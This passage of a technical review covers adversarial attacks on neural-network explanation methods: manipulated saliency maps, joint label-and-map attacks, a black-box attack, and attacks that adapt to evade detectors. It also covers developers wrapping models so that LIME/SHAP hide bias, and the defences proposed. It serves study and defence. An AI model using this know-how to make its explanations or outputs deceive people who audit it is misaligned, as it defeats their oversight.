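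$$\max_z \; \log p(c \mid g(z)) - \lambda \|z\|^2$$

The tutorial compares both remedies, the expert and the generative model, with a simple penalty on a three-layer MNIST network. The network classified the results of all three methods with full certainty, but only the two remedies produced sharp, realistic digits.

The same restriction works for counterfactual explanations if the objective also keeps $g(z)$ close to the original photograph. Sixt and Landgraf recommend *invertible models* and *conditional generative models* as more intuitive alternatives to deep Taylor decomposition, because these models show directly how an input would have to change for the network to predict another class. An invertible model assigns every image a code from which it can recover the image exactly. A conditional generative model produces images that match a given condition, such as a class.

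*Diffusion models*, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, can serve the same purpose. The search adds the classifier's gradient to these steps, while the model keeps making the image more realistic. Either the classifier must then assess images that are still noisy, or the gradient must pass back through all the steps. The second option is error-prone, as *Auto-ART* found for diffusion-based purification.

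Montavon, Samek and Müller warn that if the expert (the data model that restricts the search) fits its data too closely, the result mainly reflects the expert and can hide interesting failures of the classifier. They therefore recommend a weak expert for testing a network, such as one that only favours natural colours. To learn about a concept the network already predicts correctly, they recommend a stronger expert, because a weak one may allow results far from the data.

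The generative model's errors can also be larger than the effect under study. The autoencoder that Shamir and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 altered photographs far more than an adversarial perturbation does. If a counterfactual search starts from such a reconstruction, the reconstruction error may account for part of the change in the prediction. Invertible models avoid this error, but they can represent every image, including adversarial examples, so their protection against them depends on how the search moves through the codes.

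Even a perfect generative model would not exclude adversarial examples completely, because some can lie on the data manifold itself.

A realistic counterfactual may also suggest that the network uses more features than it does. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs only by their ears. A generative model may change the ears, muzzle and fur together, because cats' features occur together in its training images. A user would reasonably conclude that the classifier uses all three. To find out which change matters, one can apply each separately to the original photograph and record the classifier's score.

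## Changing the explanation while the prediction stays

A search for a counterfactual can accidentally produce an adversarial example. An attacker can also deliberately target the explanation, by searching for an image that looks the same and gets the same label but has a different attribution map. This image is not strictly an adversarial example, because the prediction still matches the observed pattern, but the attacker finds it in the same way, by following a gradient to a small change that a person does not notice.

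### Untargeted changes

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes that disturb the map as much as possible without prescribing a new one. If $h(x)$ is the map and $D$ measures how much two maps differ, the problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = C(x)$$

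"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" reports attacks on three kinds of saliency map, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10: plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. All three maps changed substantially while the predicted label stayed the same. In the published examples, changing each pixel by at most eight brightness steps moved the maps to parts of the image that a person would not consider relevant. Influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples behind it, were similarly easy to disturb.

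*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) repeats the geometric intuition behind these results. An ordinary attack pushes an image across the decision boundary, whereas an attack on the saliency map moves the image along the boundary without crossing it.

An untargeted attack may only scatter the map, which could warn the user that something is wrong. A map that clearly highlights the wrong object is more deceptive.

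### Copying a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map match a target $h^t$ that they had chosen in advance. Their search starts at the original image $x$ and minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|^2$$

where $p(x)$ is the network's list of outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the outputs close to their original values, and γ sets the balance between them. After each gradient step, the search clips the pixels to their valid range.

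ReLU units block this search. Reducing the first term requires computing how the map changes when a pixel changes. For a gradient map, this is the second derivative of the score. Inside a linear piece the gradient is constant, so the second derivative is zero.

The two-unit network from the worked search, $g = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.3)$, has this problem. At (0.5, 0.29), the score is 1 and the gradient is (2, 0), so the map assigns all the importance to $x_1$. At (0.515, 0.31), only 0.025 away, the score is still exactly 1, but the gradient is (2, −3) and $x_2$ has the larger entry. A search that starts at the first point cannot find this very different map by following derivatives, because a small enough step in any direction leaves the map at (2, 0).

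Dombrowski and colleagues solved this by running the search on a copy of the network with *softplus* in place of ReLU. Softplus is one of the smooth functions whose sharpness, β, Yu and colleagues varied. The gradient of this copy changes gradually, so the search has a direction to follow. In the example with β = 10, raising $x_2$ by 0.01 lowers the second entry of the map by about 0.075. Dombrowski and colleagues usually raised β from 10 to 100 during the search, which helped slightly. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. Athalye and colleagues used a similar substitution to attack defences with unusable derivatives.

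They attacked six explanation methods:

- The gradient of the score.
- The gradient multiplied by the input.
- Integrated gradients.
- Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the network.
- LRP with the z⁺-rule.
- Pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns before passing the score back.

For each explanation method, the attack was run on 100 randomly selected ImageNet images, using the network VGG-16. In each run, the search altered one image to make its explanation map match that of another. In one example, a photograph of a dog was given the explanation map of a photograph of a cat. In another, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

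The classification stayed the same in every run, and the median change in the list of outputs was on the order of 0.001. By three measures of similarity, the new maps closely resembled their targets and the altered images closely resembled the originals. The group obtained comparable results for gradient maps on three other networks, and for LRP on CIFAR-10.

Keeping the outputs constant restricts an attacker very little, partly because images have so many dimensions. For small changes, holding 1,000 class outputs constant rules out at most 1,000 independent directions. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 directions, so more than 99% of them remain available to the attacker.

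### Why the map can turn

For gradient maps, Dombrowski and colleagues traced the effect to the shape of the surfaces on which the output is constant. Let $f$ be the score of the predicted class. All inputs with the same score as the original image form a surface:

$$S = \{x : f(x) = c\}$$

If the input moves along this surface in a direction $u$, the score does not change, so $\nabla f \cdot u = 0$. This holds for every direction along the surface, so the gradient is perpendicular to it.

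Dividing the gradient by its length gives $n(x) = \nabla f(x) / \|\nabla f(x)\|$, which preserves the relative importance of the pixels. On a flat surface of constant score, $n$ is the same everywhere, so an attacker can change the map while keeping the score constant only if the surface bends.

A circle with radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$, and moving a distance $s$ along it turns the perpendicular direction by $s/R$ radians. A step of 0.1 therefore turns it by about half a degree on a circle of radius 10, but by about 57° on a circle of radius 0.1. A surface in many dimensions can bend by a different amount in each direction, and these amounts are its *principal curvatures*.

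In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. In the two-unit example, the line on which the score is 1 is straight until $x_2 = 0.3$, where it turns by 56°. The curvature at such a corner is infinite, so crossing it is enough to change the map.

### The bound and its conditions

Softplus rounds off these corners, which allowed Dombrowski and colleagues to limit how far the map can turn. Their proof has four steps:

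1. The slope of softplus is never more than 1, and its second derivative is never more than β/4. The chain rule then limits the size of the score's Hessian to $\beta \tilde{C}$, where $\tilde{C}$ depends only on the weights.
2. The curvature of the surface in any direction equals the score's second derivative in that direction divided by the length of the gradient, apart from the sign.
3. If the gradient is at least $a$ long everywhere on the relevant part of the surface, no principal curvature is larger than $\beta \tilde{C}/a$, which they write as $\beta C$.
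4. The map turns by at most the largest curvature times the distance moved. Adding this up along the shortest path on the surface gives the total.

The result is

$$\|n(x) - n(x_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x_0) \le \beta C\; d(x, x_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs. Both inputs must lie on the same surface, inside a neighbourhood in which the surface is connected.

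This distance can be much longer than the straight line between the two images. A surface may fold back on itself, so two nearly identical photographs can be far apart along it and have very different maps. A small perturbation budget therefore does not guarantee a small $d$.

The limit is also of little use for an ordinary ReLU network, because softplus approaches ReLU only as β grows, and the limit then grows without end. Even with a small β, the constant $C$ is probably very large for a deep network, because it multiplies the weight norms of many layers, like the limit on amplification that Szegedy and colleagues derived. Two directions of length 1 differ by at most 2, so any limit above 2 rules out nothing. In practice, the limit is useful for showing which quantities to reduce.

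The theorem covers only the normalised gradient. LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution pass values back by other rules, so their maps are not perpendicular to the surface. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a line that leaves the surface. Because the attack worked on all of these methods, Dombrowski and colleagues expected similar theorems to hold for the propagation methods, but left them for later work.

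### Smoothing the explanation

The bound shrinks with β, so Dombrowski and colleagues proposed *β-smoothing*. The original network still makes the prediction, but a copy with softplus units and a small β, usually around 1, produces the map. In the two-unit example, β-smoothing removes almost all of the difference between the maps:

| Input | Score | Gradient with ReLU | Gradient with softplus, β = 1 |
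|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.29) | 1 | (2, 0) | (1.24, −1.49) |
| (0.515, 0.31) | 1 | (2, −3) | (1.25, −1.51) |

Smoothing also has a drawback in this example, because the map no longer describes the network at the input itself. At the first input, a small change to $x_2$ has no effect on the real network, but $x_2$ has the larger entry in the smoothed map. That may be useful, since $x_2$ starts to matter only 0.01 away.

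In the experiments, lowering β on a manipulated image brought back a map close to the original for all six explanation methods. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues' method of averaging maps over noisy copies of the image, had the same effect. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a single ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over a suitable distribution of noise gives exactly the softplus gradient. For deeper networks, they observed only that SmoothGrad and β-smoothing produce similar maps. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while β-smoothing needs one.

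Recovering a map is an easy test of smoothing if the attacker did not expect it, so the group also aimed 100 targeted attacks at the smoothed maps. The resulting maps matched their targets less closely than those from attacks on unsmoothed maps, although the changes to the images were similar in size or slightly larger. β-smoothing and SmoothGrad gave about the same protection.

The attacks on β-smoothed maps may not have been as strong as possible. The search ran for 1,500 steps for five of the six methods on ordinary maps, but for only one method on β-smoothed maps, where the others ran for 500 steps or fewer. A search on a smoother function may need fewer steps, but longer searches would have made the comparison more convincing.

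Small values of β also made gradient maps look more like those from LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. This is not clearly an improvement, because Sixt and Landgraf found that maps made with the z⁺-rule hardly changed when they asked for an explanation of a different answer.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a much larger gain in stability for a modified integrated gradients method on ImageNet. The test searched within a radius of 0.1 for the largest change in the map, penalising any loss of margin, and then checked that the prediction had stayed the same. As in the 2019 attack, softplus replaced ReLU during the search only. On average, the new method was about 90 times as stable as the next-best one. On two of the three measures, its maps changed less under this search than any other method's did in a separate test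 that did not search for the worst direction.

Such a ratio does not measure how well the maps explain the network, because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable without explaining anything.

### Training for stable maps

Developers can also change the network so that its ordinary maps are more stable. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examines three measures, each reducing a different part of the bound. Softplus units with β = 10 limit the sharpness of each unit, weight decay keeps the weights small, and a penalty on the size of the Hessian reduces the curvature directly. With the first two in place, networks trained with a stronger Hessian penalty had maps that changed less when the image was randomly perturbed. Random perturbations are much easier to withstand than those found by a search.

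The Hessian of a photograph classifier has one entry for every pair of input values, more than 22 billion for a 224 × 224 colour image. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) therefore used the exact penalty only on three tabular datasets and estimated it elsewhere. Its own method, R2ET, instead trains the network to preserve the ranking of features by importance. This more modest goal may be enough for a user who only looks at which features rank highest.

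According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replacing the activation functions can make a network perform worse, and explicit penalties do not scale easily. The paper proposes changing the training process to make attribution maps more stable, without a new architecture or much extra computation. Adversarial training is another option, since it also lowers curvature.

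None of these methods ensures that the map marks the right part of the image. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, point out that a very stable map can still point to a misleading region. Their method, EGAT, tries to control both the stability and the content of the map by adding three terms to the ordinary classification loss:

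- A stability term penalises differences between the original image and a copy altered by PGD, both in the class probabilities and in the Grad-CAM map.
- A guidance term pulls the Grad-CAM map towards a reference map of the important regions.
- A third term blends pairs of training images from the same class and requires the prediction and the map to change accordingly. It also favours compact maps.

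Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight image collections, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. Under a ten-step PGD search with ε = 0.02, EGAT had the highest accuracy on every collection. It reached 98.2% on Caltech101, compared with 77.4% for the best competing method, and 55.7% on LabelMe, compared with 7.3%.

This gain comes far more from the stability term than from the term that guides the map. Without the stability term, accuracy under attack on LabelMe fell to 11.3%. Without the guidance term, it stayed at 55.7% on LabelMe and was still 97.3% on Caltech101. Across the eight collections, the guidance term raised accuracy under attack on two, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on five.

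Chen and colleagues conclude that guidance improves the explanations, but their results are mixed. They measured how far the predicted probability fell after removing the highlighted regions. A large fall suggests that the network depends on those regions. The guidance term increased the fall on four collections and reduced it on four. They also measured how much probability was lost when only the highlighted regions remained. Guidance improved this result on two collections and worsened it on six.

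The choice of reference map may be part of the reason. EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the photograph to avoid the cost of human annotations. Chen and colleagues argue that this copy shows contrast and object outlines, but its values only measure brightness, so for a black dog on snow, the guidance term would pull the explanation towards the snow. When they used human-labelled reference maps instead, networks classified images from unfamiliar collections more accurately, with accuracy rising from 46.6% to 56.8% in the best case.

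All the reported attacks on EGAT try to change the prediction. Chen and colleagues show three images whose maps stay on the dog under such an attack, but they do not test a search that holds the prediction constant and tries to change the map. They also do not test EGAT with only the Grad-CAM part of the stability term removed, so it is unclear how much the penalty on changes in the map contributes.

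### An attack that needs only outputs and maps

According to Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of research up to March 2024, most attacks on explanations assume that the attacker knows the network's weights and the explanation method. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe an attack that needs only the predictions and maps that a system returns. It has three steps:

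1. Find the runner-up class for the original image, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and choose the image that the network assigns to that class with the most confidence.
2. Request the map for this second image and select the pixel values with the highest positive scores.
3. Blend those values into the original image with a small weight α.

With α = 0.03, no value changes by more than eight brightness steps. Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16, and compared it with random noise. They measured the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map. With the top 10% of positive values, the changes were:

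| Network | Explanation method | Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gradient | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B16 | Gradient | 49.8% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 71.9% | 31.5% |

DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference inputs. In these four cases, the attack changed the network's confidence in the original class by about one percentage point on average.

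The attack changes the explanations clearly more than noise does on the transformer, but only barely more on ResNet-18. Noise changed ResNet-18's DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did for the top 5% of values or fewer. By a standard measure of visual similarity, the noise altered the images slightly less than the attack did, so the comparison somewhat favours the attack.

A change of 40% or 50% may leave the map's main region in place, since two maps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%. The size of the change therefore does not show which region the map now highlights. It is more worrying that ResNet-18's maps changed by more than a third under plain noise, without any attacker.

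### Heatmaps of a vision-language model

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks the heatmaps of the image-text model CLIP. CLIP divides an image into patches and turns each patch, the whole image and the text into lists of numbers. The heatmap shows how similar each patch is to a text such as "bench". The attack, X-Shift, uses a PGD-like search to make selected patches resemble another text, such as "ground", while a second term in the search objective keeps the label of the whole image the same. Further terms sharpen the heatmap and help the new text score highest in every patch. The attack also limits how many pixels it changes.

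Babadi and Karimipour call this a "grey-box" attack, but it needs the model's gradients. Anyone can compute these for CLIP, whose weights are public, but not for a model available only through a website.

They tested three versions of CLIP on three image collections and measured how far the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack overlapped. The measure divides the number of patches in both sets by the number in either, so 1 means no change. The last column converts it into the approximate share of top patches that stayed:

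| Images | Overlap measure | Top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

On average, most of the top patches stayed in place, although the published pictures show heatmaps moving from an object to the background. The attack had little effect on Flickr30k.

The evidence that the predictions stayed the same is also incomplete. Babadi and Karimipour report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average. But in a separate comparison on two MS-COCO photographs, FGSM changed the label while moving no probability by more than 0.0016, so a change of 0.004 can be large enough to change the label. In that comparison, X-Shift preserved both labels with a budget of 4/255. FGSM and PGD changed the heatmaps more, but they changed the label every time and used a budget of 128/255, which would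 visibly damage the image.

In a test of the attack's components, the heatmap shifted most when the term meant to move it was removed, although this should have left the heatmap almost unchanged. Overlap was 0.72 without the term, compared with 0.79 for the full attack and 0.82 for the heatmap term alone. Babadi and Karimipour interpret the figures the other way round, but the experiment does not show that the heatmap term causes the shift.

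Perturbations made for one version of CLIP had a weaker effect on the others. Those made for ViT-B/32 reduced the overlap to 0.59 and 0.63 on the other two versions, while those made for ViT-L/14 reduced it only to 0.78 and 0.86. The attack also changed the maps of three other explanation methods, but those maps were already diffuse for unaltered images, so changes in them are less informative.

### Altering the model instead of the input

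Someone who controls the model can make its explanations misleading without changing the input. According to Babadi and Karimipour, Heo and colleagues trained networks to give misleading Grad-CAM and LRP maps, and Slack and colleagues built a wrapper that controls the output of LIME and SHAP, which explain a prediction by querying the model on many altered copies of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these copies often lie off the data manifold. The wrapper can recognise them and pass them to a harmless model, while a biased model decides the real cases. Anders and colleagues manipulated gradient maps in a similar way, by changing how a network behaves off the manifold while preserving its predictions on the data. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) trains networks whose heatmaps point to the edges of every image. Pachl and colleagues describe a fraud-detection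 system whose altered explanations make fraudulent transactions look normal. Limiting the size of input perturbations offers no protection in these cases, because the input is genuine and the attacker is the developer or someone with the same access.

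## People judging a prediction with its explanation

A user of an explained model sees an image, a label and an explanation, such as an attribution map. She can check whether the label fits the image, whether the map marks a relevant part of the image, and whether that part supports the label. An attack goes unnoticed only if it passes every check she can make, so whether it is noticed depends on her knowledge as well as on the network's weaknesses.

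### What a person can compare

Vadillo and colleagues organised these checks into a framework but did not test it on users. Let $C(x)$ be the network's label for an image $x$, $u(x)$ the label the user would give it, and $y$ its true class. For an ordinary adversarial example, $C(x) \neq u(x) = y$, and the user can spot the mismatch once she sees the network's label.

Showing the label can help an attacker when the user is wrong. If a doctor misreads a scan that the network classifies correctly, the disagreement might make her look again. An attacker can remove this warning by changing the network's label to match hers, so that $C(x) = u(x) \neq y$. Vadillo and colleagues call this a "human error confirmation" attack. The attacker must know or guess the doctor's mistake in advance.

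An explanation gives the user something else to check, but a convincing one can also lead her to accept a wrong label she might have rejected without it.

### One skin lesion, several attacks

Take a photograph of a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network labels it "melanoma", and the map marks the irregular border of the lesion. An attacker can change the label, the map or both:

| Label | Map | What could reveal the attack |
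|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Irregular border | Nothing, since this is the original output |
| Melanoma | Another part of the lesion | Knowing which part should matter |
| Harmless mole | Irregular border | Knowing that such a border is a warning sign |
| Harmless mole | An evenly coloured patch of the lesion | Diagnosing the lesion without the network's help |
| Harmless mole | Healthy skin beside the lesion | Seeing that the map misses the lesion |

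If only the map changes, the diagnosis is still correct and gives the doctor no reason for suspicion. Pachl and colleagues describe a similar case in which an attacker moves the highlighted region on a CT scan without changing the diagnosis. A radiologist who relies on the map might then biopsy the wrong place.

If only the label changes, whether the prediction still looks right depends on how precise the map is. A dog photograph labelled "ostrich" looks wrong even if the map marks the dog perfectly. But a heatmap over a skin lesion often covers most of the lesion, where a doctor would look for either diagnosis, so the same map can seem to support both "melanoma" and "harmless mole".

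Changing both the prediction and its explanation map gives the attacker the most control, because the new map can seem to justify the wrong label. Changing both can also backfire if the map highlights healthy skin, since that fits neither diagnosis and even a patient could notice it.

### Expertise, task and type of explanation

According to Vadillo and colleagues, almost any attack can fool a user with no expertise, such as a bank customer who doesn't know how the bank assesses loans. Someone with medium expertise may be unable to diagnose skin cancer but know that the dark spots matter. To convince this person, the attacker has to make the explanation fit those spots or the predicted class. Similarly, someone who recognises reptiles but can't tell the species apart would notice a lizard labelled as a mammal, but not one labelled as another species of lizard.

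In this framework, experts by definition recognise every wrong label and explanation. An attacker can mislead them only with ambiguous cases, for example by making the network label a photograph after a secondary object in it. Real specialists make mistakes, so a dermatologist may count as an expert for one lesion but not the next.

In some tasks, a person's expertise makes no difference. Nobody has time to study a heatmap before a self-driving car reacts, so an attacker only has to change the label. When a model's credit or reoffending score overrides staff judgement, an employee may spot an error but be unable to correct it. In predictive maintenance, engineers may care more about why a machine will fail than about the prediction itself, which makes the explanation more valuable to attack than the prediction.

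Different types of explanation also hide different errors. An attribution map shows where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. Some models justify a label by pointing to similar typical examples, called prototypes. The more general these are, the more easily an attacker can find one that seems to fit both the image and a wrong label. A rule-based explanation can cite neutral reasons for a decision the model made on discriminatory grounds, and a counterfactual explanation can recommend changes that would not help.

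### A joint attack on the label and the map

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, developed an attack that chooses both the label and the map. For a target label $t$ and a target map $h^t$, it solves

$$\min_{x'} \; L(x', t) + \lambda\,\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the loss for the target label and $h(x')$ is the map of the changed image. If $h^t$ is the original image's map, the attack changes the label and tries to leave the map as it was. The search is faster if it begins with several hundred ordinary PGD steps towards the target label and only then adds the second term.

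Zhang and colleagues tested four explanation methods:

- Gradient maps.
- Class activation mapping (CAM), which combines the features in the last convolutional layer according to their weight for the class.
- MASK, the optimised deletion masks of Fong and Vedaldi.
- RTS, which trains a second network to predict such a mask in a single pass.

For gradient maps, the group used a smooth substitute for the slope of ReLU, much as Dombrowski and colleagues used softplus. MASK was harder to attack because each map is the result of an optimisation. The attack therefore alternates between improving its estimate of the mask and changing the image, taking into account how each change is likely to affect the mask.

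The experiments used two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with 1,000 correctly classified photographs for each and randomly chosen target labels. Both networks gave the target label every time when the attack also had to fool gradient maps, CAM or RTS. With MASK, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on ResNet-50 and 96% on DenseNet-169.

These rates cover only the labels. To assess the maps, Zhang and colleagues divided the area that both the old and new maps highlighted by the area that either highlighted. This overlap was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS after the joint attack, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 after ordinary PGD. The joint attack's average overlap was above 0.5 for all four methods, and Zhang and colleagues consider a map plausible above that threshold.

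The threshold comes from object detection, where it determines whether a detected box counts as correct, not from research on what people notice. Babadi and Karimipour, by contrast, took average overlaps of 0.45 to 0.55 as evidence that their attack had moved CLIP's heatmaps. The two measures differ in detail, but it is hard to tell from such a number whether a user would see a change.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a competition-winning network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven classes. The new maps' overlap with the originals exceeded 0.62 for every explanation method, so the attack from the lesion example, in which only the label changes, is technically possible on real medical images. It is unknown whether it would deceive a dermatologist, because the group judged the maps by measurement and by their own inspection. To test this directly, researchers could show doctors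 the image, label and map together and count how often the doctors accept a wrong diagnosis.

The attacker in these experiments had full access to the classifier and the explanation method. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) study attacks without such access in *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*.

### Why one image can meet both goals

Changing a prediction while keeping its explanation sounds contradictory. Zhang and colleagues attribute their success to a "prediction-interpretation gap", meaning that an explanation describes only part of what the classifier does. To test this, they chose a random label for each image and a map with no relation to it, a randomly placed rectangle or circle. ResNet-50 gave the chosen label in at least 99% of cases. The table shows how far the resulting maps were from the chosen map and from the original one, as an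 average difference per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Distance from the chosen map | Distance from the original map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The attack controlled CAM and RTS almost completely, but gradient maps much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient maps are harder to control because the attack uses the same gradient to change the label.

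They think the gap exists because each method measures only one aspect of the network. A gradient map uses only the slope at the input, MASK uses only the relation between input and output, and CAM uses only a late layer. RTS doesn't use the classifier once its own network has been trained. The attacker only has to control the aspect that the user's explanation method measures. For CAM, this is a small restriction. ResNet-50's CAM map of a 224 × 224 photograph has only 7 × 7 values before enlargement, so for small changes to the image, keeping the map constant rules out at most 49 of 150,528 independent directions.

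If this account is correct, an attack on one method should not preserve the map of another. The results mostly support this. Attacks aimed at gradient maps moved CAM's maps 0.24 from the originals, about as far as ordinary PGD did (0.22). But attacks aimed at CAM partly transferred, moving MASK's maps by 0.18 and RTS's by 0.13, compared with 0.28 and 0.22 for PGD. Zhang and colleagues describe transfer between methods as low, which fits the first result better than the second.

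Integrated gradients seems to offer more protection, because its values add up to the difference between the network's scores for the image and for a reference image. If an attack raises a class's score by 0.9, the values in that class's map must change by at least 0.9 in total. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit of this kind but acknowledge that it may be too loose to prevent an attack. The limit also applies to two maps for the same class, whereas a user normally sees the map for whichever class the network predicts. A map for "melanoma" before the attack and a map for "harmless mole" after it can have the same total, so the limit does not prevent them from looking alike.

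### Explanations that expose an attack

Ordinary PGD clearly disturbed the maps in these experiments, which suggests that explanations could help detect attacks. But a user has no original map to compare against, so a detector needs a signal it can compute from the suspicious image alone.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, obtain such a signal from occlusion. They slide a dark square across the image and measure how uncertain the network is at each of $n$ positions:

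$$H = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(-\sum_k p_{ik} \log_2 p_{ik}\Big)$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ when the square is at position $i$. If the network always stays certain of one class, $H$ is close to zero. With ten classes, $H$ can be at most 3.3. Li and colleagues expected $H$ to be higher for adversarial examples because these often lie close to a decision boundary. They flag an image if $H$ exceeds a threshold.

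They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. The table shows four of them, for a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy and a square of 7 × 7 pixels. JSMA is an attack that changes few pixels, and BIM repeats small FGSM steps. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall:

| Attack | Adversarial examples detected | False alarms on unaltered images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
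| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

Half of the test images were adversarial, so guessing would give 50%. With less accurate networks, the detector did little better than that against some attacks. Li and colleagues compare the 76% for PGD with the roughly 47% that adversarial training achieved against the same attack. But the 47% is a network's accuracy at choosing among ten classes, so the comparison doesn't show that the detector protects better.

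The results would probably be worse in practice. Li and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. Adversarial examples would also be much rarer than in the study. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the false-alarm rate for PGD would produce about 230 false alarms for every real attack.

None of the ten attacks took the detector into account. In the table, the detector caught most examples from DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary. This suggests that an attack could account for the detector by continuing the search until occlusion no longer changes the wrong label.

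Explanations may also show which part of an image an attacker changed. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer restricted each attack to one region of a photograph in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They used 112 of their own photographs to make 608 adversarial examples that the network Inception v3 labelled "wolf spider". They compared the attacked region with the pixels that three explanation methods ranked as most important. All three methods found the region better than random selection did. LIME, which queries the model on altered copies of the image, had the best average rank, at 1.36, followed by guided backpropagation at 2.06 and gradient maps at 2.58.

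LIME may lead partly because it selects whole segments of the image, and the attacked regions were also whole segments, although a different algorithm drew them. The other two methods select individual pixels. The experiment measures how well a method locates a known attack, not whether it can tell an attacked image from an unaltered one. The attacks were not designed to mislead the explanation methods, and a perturbation spread over the whole image would leave no region to find.

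### Attackers who know about the detector

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this knowledge can matter, using *feature squeezing*, a detector that does not rely on explanations. It compares the network's output for an image with its output for a simplified copy. With slightly blurred copies, it detected 98.6% of the joint attacks on MASK and 99.0% of those on RTS. They then added a term to the attack that kept the two outputs similar. Detection fell to 16.5% and 3.4%, while the maps stayed about as close to the originals as before. The occlusion detector also compares outputs for altered copies of an image, so its accuracy against uninformed attacks is weak evidence of how it would perform against an informed one.

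A more demanding defence would show or combine several explanations, since an attack on one explanation method often disturbs the others. Zhang and colleagues propose this but note that the methods can disagree on unaltered images and that an attacker can include all of them in the search. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, also propose an ensemble based on explanation methods, and observe that most earlier defences remained vulnerable to combined attacks and to counterattacks.

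Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of RTS on joint attacks, rewarding it for producing a different map when an attack had changed the image. Its maps for unaltered images stayed almost the same, but the joint attack could no longer reproduce those maps, and the difference was visible in the published examples. This goal conflicts with training methods such as EGAT, which penalise any difference between the maps of an image and its adversarial copy. If an attack changes the label despite such training, a stable map may hide the error. To warn the user, a map should change when the prediction becomes wrong and otherwise stay the same.

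### Perturbations that also affect people

All these checks depend on the perturbation not changing what the user sees. The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues shows that a perturbation can change this when the user has only a moment to look, although their perturbations were up to five times the usual limit of eight brightness steps. This is a greater concern for someone who screens images quickly than for a doctor who studies one scan.

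Attacks on robust networks can mislead people even without time pressure. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network with some images that most human labellers put in the same wrong class as the network did. Comparing the label with one of these images would not reveal the attack, and a map marking the altered features would make the wrong label more convincing.
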